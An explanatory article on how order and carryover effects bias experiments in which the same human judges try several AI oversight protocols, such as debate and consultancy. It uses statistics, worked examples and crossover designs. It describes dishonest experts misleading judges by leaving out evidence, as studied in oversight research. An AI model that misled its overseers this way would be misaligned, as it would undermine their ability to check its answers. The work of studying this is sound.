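# Order and carryover effects when the same judges try several AI oversight protocols

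## What the experiments compare and how order can affect judges

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people who check their answers. A developer who trains a model on human ratings needs raters who can tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the difficulty as getting a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system being supervised. Researchers cannot score a remedy on questions that nobody can answer, so they simulate the problem with questions whose answers they already know. They give an expert the relevant information, withhold it from a non-expert judge, and count how often the judge chooses the correct answer. They vary the protocol, which is the set procedure for giving the judge help, or none, in deciding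 which answer is correct.

Many of these experiments put the same judges through several protocols. This saves money and removes much of the noise that comes from differences between people, but it also allows order effects, in which what a judge did earlier in the experiment can change how well they do later. A judge may learn something under one protocol, tire, or grow suspicious, and carry that into the next. Part of the measured difference between two protocols may then be due to the order in which the judges used them.

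### One question under three protocols

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses hard reading-comprehension questions about old science fiction stories. In one story, "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov is trying to swap places with an American colonel. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A, which is correct, is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge sees the question and both answers but cannot read the story.

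Under unassisted judgment, the judge has no other information. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call this the naive baseline in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges got 60% of such questions right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Michael and colleagues did not run it as a separate condition, but they asked judges for a probability before each debate began. In 91% of debates, the judge started between 45% and 55%. The judge of the Pashkov debate started at exactly 50%.

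In a debate, two experts who have read the story argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. In this case, the experts were people who could back their claims with verified quotations. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured any disturbance close to the United States, and after the opening speeches the judge gave B's answer a 70% chance of being right. Debater A then quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for A.

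In a consultancy, one expert argues for a single assigned answer, which in the standard version is correct half the time. Another judge answered the Pashkov question in this format, with a consultant assigned to argue for B. Over eleven speeches, the consultant mentioned the arrest of two Cubans but never quoted the passages that show Pashkov framing them. The judge asked for the opening of the story and then its end, remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence, and chose B with 60% confidence.

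Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts for their clear contrast, so they illustrate the protocols but don't show how judges do on average. On average, their judges scored 84% in debates between people and 74% in consultancies with people. In the study by Khan and colleagues, where language models played the experts, human judges scored 88% in debates and 78% in consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also summarises the literature as favouring debate, although Michael and colleagues found no significant difference when GPT-4 played the experts. Because a gap of ten points is small, an order effect of three or four points would matter.

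### Why researchers reuse judges

In a between-judge design, researchers randomly assign each judge to one protocol. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses this design, with participants divided among consultancy, two kinds of debate and two kinds of group deliberation. In a within-judge design, each judge works under two or more protocols. Khan and colleagues used this design in their main experiment, where every judge handled both debates and consultancies.

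The main statistical reason to reuse judges is that they differ widely in skill, as the New York University results show. Suppose Ann gets 90% of debates and 80% of consultancies right, and Ben gets 75% and 65%, so each is ten points more accurate with debate. If Ann judges only debates and Ben only consultancies, debate appears to raise accuracy by 25 points. If they swap, it appears to lower it by five. Randomly assigning a large number of judges brings the average difference back to ten, but with few judges, chance differences in skill between the groups can outweigh the effect of the protocol. When both judges use both protocols, each serves as their own control, and the difference is ten points for both.

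Experiments usually have few judges because trained judges are expensive. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people at $35 an hour, trained them for a week on 24 questions, filtered them for a week on 24 more, and kept 21. If they had then assigned each remaining judge to only one of their four main protocols (debate and consultancy, each with and without live questions from the judge), each protocol would have had about five judges. Accuracy also varied more between judges under consultancy than under debate, so the consultancy groups would have had noisier scores but no more people.

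When the same judges try several protocols, the timing of each protocol can affect their judgments. Each stretch of a judge's work is called a period, and the order in which a judge uses the protocols is called a sequence. Order effects include period effects and carryover, and both have several possible causes. For oversight experiments, these causes are hypotheses. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues compared judges who used the protocols in different sequences, though both groups took precautions against some of the causes and recorded behaviour that makes others plausible.

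### Period effects: practice and fatigue

A period effect is a change over time that does not depend on which protocol came before. The clearest example is general practice, as judges get used to the interface, the conventions of the stories, and how question writers think. Knowing how question writers think matters a lot when the task is to pick the answer that the question's author marked as correct.

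Judges also learn how to state a probability. Khan and colleagues at first showed trainees a score that rewards well-calibrated confidence, and many trainees concluded that they could maximise it by always giving the most extreme number. The researchers removed the score and had everyone do an hour or two of calibration exercises before the main experiments. If a judge had instead learned calibration on their own halfway through the trial, their confidence ratings would have improved under whichever protocol came second.

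Feedback helps judges improve faster with practice. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every session so that they would adjust their strategy and become as effective as possible. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, to reduce learning effects. Withholding feedback probably makes judges slower to learn which of their judgments were wrong, but it doesn't stop them from becoming familiar with the genre or quicker with the interface.

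Fatigue has the opposite effect, because tired readers miss things. In the final test of the study by Khan and colleagues, each judge answered 47 questions over four weeks. Most questions came with a transcript of up to 900 words, and all required a written explanation. Inattentiveness contributed to a quarter of the wrong debate judgments in that study and to 38% of those in the New York University study, but neither figure shows that fatigue was the cause.

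Fatigue is purely a period effect only if every protocol tires judges equally, which seems unlikely. Consultancies with human experts took 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates, and judges told Michael and colleagues that the consultancies felt considerably harder. Khan and colleagues received questionnaire answers from 16 annotators, 75% of whom found debates easier to judge. If a morning of consultancies tires a judge more than a morning of debates would have, the extra tiredness is carryover.

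### Carryover: strategy, trust, beliefs and memory

Carryover is the effect of an earlier protocol on performance under a later one. In comparing debate with consultancy, the most interesting form is a strategy that a judge learns in one and applies in the other. At New York University, the participants met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong and compiled tactics for questioning consultants. One was to push for a lot of evidence, since no opponent will supply the other side. Another was to present the rival account to the consultant, who will then work harder to find passages against it and may make a mistake. Judges could also ask for the text around a quotation by line number, or ask about unexplored parts of the story chosen at random.

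Judges may plausibly also carry strategies from debate to consultancy. At one point in the Pashkov consultancy, the judge asked what a dishonest debater would use to support answer A, and told the consultant to quote it. In effect, the judge was asking a lone expert to play the missing opponent. The participants as a group had plenty of experience with debates before they started consultancy, so the question may be an example of carryover. But a sharp judge who had never seen a debate might have asked it too, and we can't tell from a single transcript which explanation is right.

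Earlier sessions may also change how much a judge trusts the expert. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests that consultancy can induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. Khan and colleagues saw something similar in 14% of their wrong consultancy judgments, where the judge agreed with a mistaken consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. A judge who has just spent a week on debates, in each of which one expert defended a wrong answer, might trust a consultant less. A run of honest consultants could also make a judge too trusting of the next confident debater.

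A judge's belief about how often experts are right is separate from trust in a particular expert, and Khan and colleagues changed their design because of that belief. If every judge saw equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, a judge could work out that exactly six of twelve were arguing for the correct answer. After confidently agreeing with the first six, that judge should reject the other six without reading their arguments. To prevent this, the researchers randomly chose which side the consultant argued in each transcript.

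Drawing each consultant's honesty at random gives judges uneven experiences. With twelve fair draws, about one judge in seven will meet at least nine honest consultants or at least nine dishonest ones, and may conclude that experts are usually honest or usually dishonest. Judges can carry such a view from one protocol to another. In debate, exactly one of the two experts has the correct answer, so judges learn that experts are right half the time. A judge who begins with consultancies without being told the rate may start by assuming that experts are usually right.

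Remembering a question or story could plausibly affect a judge's later decisions, even without an experiment to show it. A judge who had watched the Pashkov debate would already know about the planted invoice when the Pashkov consultancy began, so the consultant's omissions would not fool them. Even a different question about the same story would be compromised, since the judge would already know much of the plot. Michael and colleagues therefore let each participant judge only one question per story. Khan and colleagues applied the same rule across all their human experiments, and had 200 usable questions after filtering for difficulty and clarity.

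A judge who has watched a debate about a question will remember it, so any unassisted answer to that question must come first. Studies that record a judgment before and after each session, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) does with claims about COVID-19, therefore have a fixed order in every before-and-after comparison. Varying the order requires questions the judge has not yet seen for the unassisted condition.

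### When one protocol teaches more than the other

There is some reason to expect that debate and consultancy leave unequal amounts of carryover, which is harder to handle than equal carryover. A judge who has watched debaters expose quotations that their opponents left out has learned how a plausible case can rest on omission, so they may question a lone consultant better. Judges have much room to improve at this. Failure to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant contributed to 52% of the wrong judgments in human consultancies at New York University, and to 74% of the wrong consultancy judgments that Khan and colleagues examined.

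Practice with consultants may add little to judging debates, because the opposing debater can read the story and has a motive to look for what the other side leaves out. In 67% of the wrong debate judgments that Khan and colleagues examined, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly. Judges cannot supply better quotations however much they practice, because they cannot read the story. Some habits might still transfer. For example, a judge who learned patience from working with consultants may be less likely to stop a debate after one round, an error that figured in a quarter of the debate mistakes at New York University.

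The format also affects what a wary judge can do. In Khan and colleagues' static consultancies, a language model had already asked the questions and the human judge only read the transcript, so the judge could doubt the consultant but could not ask follow-up questions.

If the asymmetry is real, judges who take debate first will do better at consultancy than newcomers would, while judges who take consultancy first will do about as well at debate as newcomers. Averaging over both sequences would then understate the advantage of debate. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) calls the difference between the average carryover from one protocol and the average carryover from the other the "carryover gap". The size of this gap determines how far off the average over both sequences is.

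## How carryover biases a comparison of two protocols

Researchers who compare debate with consultancy using the same judges can counterbalance the order, so that half of the judges take debate first and the other half take consultancy first. Each protocol then appears equally often in each position, which cancels the effect of general practice but not a carryover gap.

### The two-period model

In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Shiyao Liu and Junni Zhang model an experiment with two treatments and two periods, in which researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the two sequences. Applied to oversight, the model splits the average accuracy of a group of judges into five parts:

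- *a* is the accuracy of newcomers under consultancy.
- *t* is the amount that debate adds to the accuracy of newcomers. This is the true effect that the experimenters want to measure.
- *p* is the period effect, such as the gain from general practice.
- *u* is the carryover from debate to a later consultancy.
- *v* is the carryover from consultancy to a later debate.

Any of the last three can be negative, for example if fatigue outweighs practice. The comparison depends only on averages, so judges can differ in all five. The two sequences then produce four average scores.

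| Sequence | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Debate first | *a* + *t* (debate) | *a* + *p* + *u* (consultancy) |
| Consultancy first | *a* (consultancy) | *a* + *p* + *t* + *v* (debate) |

A first-period comparison uses only each judge's first protocol. It subtracts *a* from *a* + *t* and gives the true effect, *t*. The same subtraction in the second period gives *t* + *d*, where *d* = *v* − *u* is the carryover gap, the difference between the two carryovers. Practice cancels out because both groups have had the same amount of it. A pooled comparison averages the two periods and gives *t* + *d*/2.

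The first-period comparison is between different judges, although each judge later uses other protocols in the same experiment. Nobody has used another protocol yet, so carryover cannot affect the comparison. It does require that judges don't change their behaviour because of what comes next. Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, call this the assumption of no anticipation, and consider it plausible when participants don't know which treatment they will get later. The comparison also requires that judges don't teach each other. At New York University, participants met to share tactics, so a judge could have learned from colleagues' experience with a protocol the judge had not yet tried.

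### A worked example

Suppose new judges get 80% of debates and 70% of consultancies right. General practice raises their accuracy by four percentage points on whichever protocol they judge second. Judges who start with debate gain another six points in consultancy, because they have learned to ask what a lone consultant is leaving out. Judges who start with consultancy get only the four-point practice gain when they move to debate.

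| Sequence | First period | Second period | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate first | 80% (debate) | 80% (consultancy) | 0 points |
| Consultancy first | 70% (consultancy) | 84% (debate) | 14 points |

Debate leads by ten points in the first period (80 against 70) and by four in the second (84 against 80), so the pooled lead is seven. In symbols, *t* is 10, *d* is −6, and *t* + *d*/2 is 7. Pooling understates debate's real advantage by three points. Recruiting more judges would not correct this, because a larger sample would only estimate the seven-point lead more precisely.

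Without counterbalancing, the error could be larger. If every judge started with debate, the lead would be zero, and the experimenters would conclude that debate doesn't help. If every judge started with consultancy, the lead would be 14 points, because practice would count in debate's favour. The pooled lead of seven is the average of 0 and 14. Practice takes four points off debate's lead when debate comes first and adds four when it comes second, so its effect cancels in the average. The six points of carryover affect only the judges who took debate first, so averaging only halves their effect, to three points.

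A gap can also make debate look better than it is. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) shows that the direction of the bias depends on whether using the better treatment first raises or lowers later results, relative to using the other one first. If it raises them, as in the example, pooling understates the benefit. A researcher testing only whether debate beats consultancy is then no more likely to get a false positive, but is more likely to miss a real advantage. If it lowers them, pooling overstates the benefit and false positives become more common.

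Shi and Ye's main example is an HIV-prevention trial in which girls and young women aged 16 to 21 used both a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill. Participants who started with the ring, which needs no daily effort, might then find the pill especially burdensome and take it less reliably, which would exaggerate the ring's advantage. Similarly, judges used to debates, where an opponent finds the missing evidence, might find consultancy tedious and put in less effort than newcomers would. Shi and Ye call this behavioural carryover and warn that a washout (a gap between treatments) can hardly remove it.

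### Equal carryover, and effects that change with experience

Carryover does not bias the pooled comparison if it is equal for both protocols. Suppose judging debates first adds six points to accuracy in consultancy, and judging consultancies first adds six points to accuracy in debate. Second-period accuracy is then 90% for debate and 80% for consultancy, so the lead is still ten points. Equal carryover cancels as practice does, because it raises both second-period scores by the same amount. Liu and Zhang emphasise that carryover from the two protocols only has to be equal on average. Some judges can learn a lot and others nothing.

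With only two periods and two sequences, researchers can't tell a carryover gap from a protocol effect that changes with experience. In the worked example, debate's lead fell from ten points to four. One explanation is that debates taught judges something useful for consultancy. Another is that experience of any kind makes judges six points better at handling a lone consultant, on top of the four points of general practice. If so, judges who spent the first period on consultancies would also reach 80% in a second round of consultancies. But the experiment has no judges who do two rounds of consultancy, and both explanations predict the same four averages for the groups it does include.

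Jiang and Ding prove that with only two sequences, researchers can estimate the first-period effect without bias, but need further assumptions to do the same for the second-period effect or the carryover. Adding two groups that repeat a protocol, one with debate twice and one with consultancy twice, solves the problem. If the six points come from experience with debate, judges who repeat consultancy will score 74% in the second period, while those who switch from debate will score 80%. If the six points come from experience of any kind, both groups will score 80%. However, judges who repeat a protocol provide no within-judge comparison between the two.

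The explanation also determines what the pooled figure means. If there is no carryover and debate helps experienced judges less, seven points is a correct estimate of the average of two real effects, ten points for newcomers and four for experienced judges. Shi and Ye show that pooling recovers this average without assuming that the effect stays constant. A developer who employs the same judges for years might care mostly about the four points. But if the gap between ten and four comes from carryover, debate's lead among judges who only ever use one protocol is still ten points in the second period, and the pooled figure understates it.

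### Ceilings on accuracy

A gap can also appear when practice improves judges' skill equally under both protocols, because accuracy has a ceiling. Suppose practice with either protocol halves the errors judges make afterwards. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% in debate and from 70% to 85% in consultancy. Debate's lead falls from ten points to five, so *d* is −5 and the pooled lead is 7.5.

Fatigue would have the opposite effect. If tired judges made a fifth more errors under both protocols, accuracy would fall to 76% under debate and 64% under consultancy. Debate's lead would grow to 12 points, and the pooled lead would be 11.

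In their appendix, Liu and Zhang define the gap as the second-period effect minus the first-period effect. The bias of *d*/2 therefore arises whether the gap comes from a ceiling, a change with experience or something carried over from one protocol.

Whether a ceiling produces a gap depends on the scale. In both examples and both periods, judges make two errors in debate for every three in consultancy, so the ratio of errors shows no gap. Researchers who expect a ceiling could report this ratio next to the difference in points. They could also choose harder questions, which leave more room for improvement. The practical ceiling may be well below 100%, since practice cannot make up for a debater who quotes the wrong passages.

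### Weighing bias against precision

The first-period comparison avoids the carryover gap but discards half of the data. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the gap and the number of judges.

Suppose an experiment has 40 judges, 20 in each sequence. Within each period and sequence, judges' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between a judge's scores in the two periods is 0.5.

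For the first-period comparison, the average score of 20 judges has a variance of 10²/20, or 5. The difference between the averages of two separate groups has a variance of 5 + 5, or 10, so the standard error is √10, or about 3.2 points. For the pooled comparison, researchers subtract each judge's consultancy score from the same judge's debate score. This difference has a variance of 100 + 100 − (2 × 0.5 × 100), or 100. Averaging it over each group of 20 judges gives a variance of 5 per group, and averaging the two groups gives (5 + 5)/4, or 2.5. The standard error is therefore about 1.6 points, half that of the first-period comparison.

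Part of this improvement comes from subtracting out skill, and part comes from having twice as many scores. Shi and Ye show that, when there is no carryover and the scores vary equally in both periods, the pooled comparison needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many participants as a between-participant trial for the same statistical power, where *r* is the correlation. That is a quarter as many participants with a correlation of 0.5, and half as many with no correlation.

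The mean squared error combines bias and precision by adding the squared bias to the squared standard error. The first-period comparison has no bias, so its mean squared error is just its squared standard error, 10. For the pooled comparison it is 2.5 + *d*²/4, which is less than 10 only when the gap *d* is smaller than about 5.5 points. With the six-point gap of the first example, the two errors are close, at 11.5 for pooling and 10 for the first period alone.

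The example's correlation of 0.5 favours pooling more than a real experiment might. It means that lasting differences in skill account for half of the variation in scores, and luck and other passing influences account for the rest. At an accuracy of about 75%, luck alone would account for more than half unless each judge answered at least 38 questions per period. Khan and colleagues' judges answered only 47, spread over several protocols. With fewer questions, scores are noisier and the correlation is lower, so pooling removes less of the variation.

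The comparison also gives the pooled design twice as much judging time. If 80 judges instead worked one period each, for the same total hours, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and pooling would be the worse choice once the gap exceeded 3.2 points. Alternatively, each of the original 40 judges could spend both periods on one protocol, answering twice as many questions. If luck with the questions accounts for the other half of the variation and debate's effect stays constant, the standard error would be about 2.7 points and the break-even gap about 4.5. A between-judge design becomes attractive even for a small expected gap when training judges is cheap, but 80 judges may not be an option when training is expensive, as it was for Khan and colleagues.

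### Why a test for carryover does not justify pooling

A test of whether the gap differs from zero has little chance of detecting a gap that matters. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that pooling is safe.

The estimated gap is the second-period lead minus the first-period lead, which is equivalent to adding each judge's two scores and comparing the totals between sequences. In the worked example, judges who take consultancy first total 154 points (70 + 84) and judges who take debate first total 160 (80 + 80), so the gap is −6. Adding a judge's two scores counts the judge's skill twice, whereas subtracting one from the other would cancel it. Each total has a variance of 100 + 100 + (2 × 0.5 × 100), or 300, so with 40 judges the standard error of the gap is about 5.5 points.

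The break-even gap, above which pooling is the worse choice, is also about 5.5 points because it equals the standard error of the gap estimate whenever scores vary equally in the two periods. A test at the usual 5% level detects a gap of that size only about 17% of the time. Adding judges reduces the standard error and the break-even gap together, so this detection rate stays the same.

With 80% power, detecting the six-point gap would take about 260 judges, while detecting debate's ten-point effect from the first period alone would take about 32. Liu and Zhang prove that the carryover test has less power than the first-period test when the gap is no larger than the treatment effect and people who score high in one period tend to score high in the other. They consider both conditions normal in social science. They conclude that a non-significant carryover test doesn't justify pooling. Either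 the test was too weak to tell us much, or the study was large enough to find the treatment effect without pooling.

Liu and Zhang demonstrate the problem with a survey experiment in which 453 people rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", using a three-point scale. The carryover test found no significant carryover. Liu and Zhang then added some by subtracting 0.20 from the second answer of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. This moved the pooled estimate, originally −0.28, by 0.10, but the test still found no significant carryover.

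Using this test to choose an estimate creates another problem. In Grizzle's 1965 two-step procedure, the researcher pools both periods if the carryover test is not significant and uses only the first period if it is. Either way, the researcher reports an ordinary confidence interval, as if the test had not determined the estimate. The statistician Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that such intervals are unreliable. In one of his cases, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 8.5% with no carryover gap and just over 50% with the worst possible gap. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, calls the procedure unacceptable and laments that researchers were still using it more than 30 years later.

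In the 40-judge experiment, the procedure fails even when there is no gap. The carryover test then gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the researcher uses the first-period comparison instead. But a false alarm usually happens because chance made the first-period lead unusually large or small, so that the two periods looked different. After a false alarm, the first-period estimate is off by about 6.4 points on average, and its 95% interval contains the true effect less than half of the time. Senn pointed out in 2002 that the first-period estimate is biased after a significant carryover test, and the review *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) repeats this criticism.

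When there is no real gap, the two-step interval in this experiment contains the true effect 92.6% of the time over all outcomes, instead of 95%. A real gap lowers this rate further, because the test usually misses the gap and the researcher pools the data. The rate is about 59% with a gap of six points and falls to its lowest, 47%, with a gap of about 8.9 points.

Liu and Zhang extend Freeman's result to unequal groups and to outcomes that aren't normally distributed. They find that, when there is no gap, the two-step interval contains the true difference less often than it should exactly when pooling is more precise than using the first period alone, the only case in which researchers would want to pool. For the welfare survey, the interval's coverage is 92.4% with no gap and 43.3% with a gap of 0.19 on the three-point scale. The carryover test would detect a gap of that size only about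 a third of the time.

The two-step procedure works with a large enough sample, because the test then almost always detects the gap and the researcher uses only the first period. If the researcher always pools instead, the pooled interval narrows around *t* + *d*/2 as the sample grows, and the chance that it contains *t* approaches zero.

### Estimating the effect

Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that lets the effect of the protocol differ between periods:

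accuracy = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × debate + *b*₂ × second period + *b*₃ × (debate × second period) + error

Here "debate" is 1 for debate scores and 0 for consultancy scores, and "second period" is 1 in the second period and 0 in the first. The first-period lead is *b*₁, the estimated carryover gap is *b*₃, and the pooled lead is *b*₁ + *b*₃/2. In the worked example, *b*₀ is 70, *b*₁ is 10, *b*₂ is 10 and *b*₃ is −6, so the pooled lead is again seven. The ten points for *b*₂ are the change in consultancy scores from the first period to the second, which combines four points of general practice with six points of carryover from debate.

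The term for the protocol in each period matters most when the two sequences have different numbers of judges, as can happen when some drop out. Suppose there is no carryover, debate's true lead is ten points, practice adds four points to scores in the second period, and two thirds of the judges take debate first. Debate then leads by six points among those judges and by 14 among the rest. A simple average over all judges gives 8.7 because the practice effect no longer cancels. The recommended regression gives both sequences equal weight and recovers the ten points.

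Liu and Zhang simulated a similar case, with a true effect of 0.50 and twice as many people in one sequence as in the other. A regression without the period terms gave an average estimate of 0.37, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 7.7% of runs. With the period terms, the average estimate was 0.50, and the intervals contained the true effect in 94.6% of runs.

The standard errors should be clustered by judge to allow for each judge's scores being related. Treating 40 judges with 40 answers each as 1,600 independent observations would misstate the uncertainty. Clustering works best with many judges, so an experiment with about 20 needs a correction for small samples. If ten judges answer the same misleading question, their errors are related too. Clustering by judge doesn't allow for this, so the analysis has to deal with it separately.

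Even with the right regression, readers need the results for each period to assess the gap for themselves. Medical researchers often leave them out. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 83 trials of glaucoma treatments in which patients received more than one treatment. Only 19% reported first-period results separately, and only 23% gave a measure of precision that accounted for each patient serving as their own control. An oversight experiment with two protocols could avoid the problem by publishing the four averages, one for each sequence in each period, and the number of judges in each sequence.

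### How large a gap would overturn the result

Liu and Zhang ask how large the gap would have to be to change the conclusion, rather than testing whether it is zero. If the true gap is *d*, the corrected effect is the pooled estimate minus *d*/2. Researchers can try different values of *d* until the 95% interval for the corrected effect includes zero. For a positive effect, this happens when *d* reaches twice the lower end of the original interval.

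In the 40-judge experiment, a pooled lead of seven points has a 95% interval from about 3.9 to 10.1. The lead would become non-significant if the gap were +7.8 points, meaning that earlier consultancies helped with debate by 7.8 points more than earlier debates helped with consultancy. That gap would be larger than the estimated effect of debate, and in the opposite direction to the asymmetry that seems most plausible. If the real gap is −6, correcting for it raises the lead from seven points to ten. Carryover therefore probably doesn't overturn the conclusion that debate helps, but it could change the estimate of how much debate helps by several points.

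To see what gaps occur in practice, Liu and Zhang examined 33 papers, mostly in political science, that previous researchers had classified as within-subject studies. Only eight had the design and data needed to calculate a gap, and six of those had a significant pooled result. They added two more papers, for a total of 25 significant comparisons. The estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled effect, ignoring direction. The gap needed to overturn the results averaged 1.17 times the pooled effect.

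The gap was larger than the threshold in only one paper, a study of partisan news with an average of 24 participants per comparison. That gap was in the direction that makes the pooled effect too small, as was the average gap in five of the eight papers.

The true gaps in these studies may be smaller than the estimates, because random error inflates the average size of a gap when researchers ignore its sign. Even studies with no true gap would contribute to the average of 0.35. But oversight experiments may produce larger gaps than surveys do. Most of these participants gave opinions or rated short descriptions, so they had little to learn from one answer to the next, whereas a judge who spends weeks questioning experts is acquiring a skill. An average from survey research is a reasonable starting point for choosing values of *d*, but it is weak evidence that the gap between debate and consultancy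 is small.

Liu and Zhang favour within-subject designs, for good reasons. Collecting more data from the same people doesn't weaken the first period, which remains a valid between-judge experiment whatever happens in the second. Pooling the periods shortened the confidence interval by 53% in the survey on welfare, and it improved precision in all eight of the papers with significant results. They recommend that researchers explain why they expect the two protocols to leave similar carryover, and report how large a difference in carryover would overturn the result.

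For oversight, how well this advice applies depends on the question. If researchers only want to know whether debate beats consultancy, a pooled estimate can answer that despite a moderate gap. A developer deciding whether debate is worth the cost of a second expert needs to know the size of the advantage, and for that a gap of six points is a serious error. The data can be reanalyzed only if the experimenters record which protocol each judge used first. Of the 25 papers from which Liu and Zhang could not calculate a gap, 14 had given everyone the same first treatment or none. For the other 11, the most common obstacle was missing data, such as the order of the treatments.

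## Ordering three or more protocols

With two protocols, putting each one first equally often also makes each follow the other equally often. With three or more, a schedule can put every protocol in every position equally often and still have one protocol come right after the same other protocol whenever it isn't first.

### Why three protocols need all six orders

D stands for debate, C for consultancy and U for unassisted judgment. The simplest way to balance positions is a Latin square, in which each protocol appears once in every sequence and once in every position.

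| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | U |
| 2 | C | U | D |
| 3 | U | D | C |

General practice adds the same amount to all three averages. But whenever consultancy (C) isn't in the first period, it comes right after debate (D), as in groups 1 and 3, while debate never comes right after consultancy.

Suppose that newcomers again get 80% of debates and 70% of consultancies right, and that judging debates adds six points to the judge's score on the next protocol. Two of the three groups go straight from debate to consultancy, which raises the average consultancy score by four points. If the other protocols have no carryover effect, debate's measured lead over consultancy is six points instead of ten.

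The only other Latin square for three protocols is DUC, UCD, CDU. In this square, U directly follows D unless U comes first, and C never directly follows D, so the experiment would understate debate's lead over unassisted judgment instead. Together the two squares make up all six possible orders: DCU, DUC, CDU, CUD, UDC and UCD. Across these orders, each of the transitions DC, DU, CD, CU, UD and UC occurs twice. Medical researchers use the same schedule. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* (Jiang and Chinchilli, 2026) reanalyses a trial that randomised 210 adults to the six orders of three lung treatments.

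### A square for four protocols

Four protocols have 24 possible orders, but a study needs only four of them to make each protocol directly follow every other equally often. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to construct such a set. His method takes *n* sequences when the number of protocols *n* is even and 2*n* when it is odd, so three protocols need six sequences, four need four, and five need ten.

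Call the four protocols A, B, C and D, so that C and D no longer stand for consultancy and debate. One Williams square is:

| Sequence | Transitions |
|---|---|
| ABDC | A to B, B to D, D to C |
| BCAD | B to C, C to A, A to D |
| CDBA | C to D, D to B, B to A |
| DACB | D to A, A to C, C to B |

Each of the 12 possible transitions occurs once, and each letter appears once in each position. With the letters arranged alphabetically in a circle, the first sequence moves forward one step (A to B), then two (B to D), then three (D to C). Each later sequence shifts every letter one place along the circle, so a step of each length starts once from each letter, which produces all 12 transitions.

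Simple rotation starts each sequence one protocol later than the last (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC). Each protocol appears once in each position, but B directly follows A in three of the four sequences and A never directly follows B. For larger numbers of protocols, researchers can generate and check a schedule with software such as R Project's *crossdes-package* (2013).

### What the balance makes possible

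Balancing positions removes practice and fatigue effects from the simple averages if they change scores by the same amount under every protocol. Carryover can still bias these averages when transitions are balanced, because no protocol ever follows itself. Over the six orders, a third of consultancy blocks come straight after debate and gain six points, while no debate block does. This raises consultancy's average by two points and reduces debate's measured lead to eight. A difference in carryover between two protocols biases their simple comparison by that difference divided by the number of protocols, so the bias is half the difference with two protocols and a third with three.

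A regression can remove the remaining two points by estimating carryover and subtracting it. In the standard model, which *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* sets out, a judge's score is the sum of five parts:

score = judge + period + current protocol + previous protocol + error

The previous-protocol term is zero in the first period. Because some judges reach consultancy from debate and others from unassisted judgment, the analyst can estimate how much more one leaves behind than the other. The estimate is valid under these assumptions:

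- Researchers assign judges to sequences at random.
- Judges don't share tactics or behave differently because of what they expect to do later.
- Practice and fatigue add the same number of points under every protocol.
- Carryover comes only from the immediately preceding protocol.
- Carryover from a protocol is the same size whichever protocol comes next, and in every period.
- Judges don't drop out for reasons related to how they would have scored.

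If the assumptions hold, the correction increases the standard error only slightly. With 42 judges, seven per order, whose scores vary as in the earlier 40-judge example, the simple comparison of debate with consultancy has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the corrected comparison has one of 1.7. The difference in carryover has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 5.5 in the two-protocol experiment. Judges work three periods instead of two, but most of the improvement comes from estimating carryover within judges, which isn't possible with two protocols in two periods.

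The three-sequence Latin square allows the same correction, but the standard error doubles to 3.5 points. That is hardly better than the first-period comparison, which has a standard error of 3.8 points and needs no assumptions about carryover.

Using all six orders also lets the analyst test whether the model fits. After allowing for period effects, a design with *p* periods and *g* sequences provides (*p* − 1)(*g* − 1) independent within-judge comparisons. The six orders provide ten. Estimating differences between protocols uses two and estimating differences in carryover uses another two, which leaves six for testing the fit. The three-sequence square provides only four, so it leaves none for the test. The Williams square for four protocols provides nine and uses six, which leaves three.

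### Carryover that the model misses

The assumptions about carryover are doubtful for judges who learn a strategy. For example, debate might teach judges to ask what a lone expert is leaving out. This should help them with consultancy but not with unassisted judgment, which involves no expert. They should also remember the strategy after a block of unassisted questions. The table shows the average result from the six orders when debate's true lead over consultancy among newcomers is ten points and debate is the only source of carryover.

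| Debate adds six points to | Simple lead | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever comes next | 8 | 10 |
| Consultancy, if it comes next | 8 | 8.75 |
| Any later consultancy | 7 | 7.25 |

The correction works fully only in the first row, where the assumptions hold. In the last row, which is probably closest to how judges learn, it recovers a quarter of a point out of three points.

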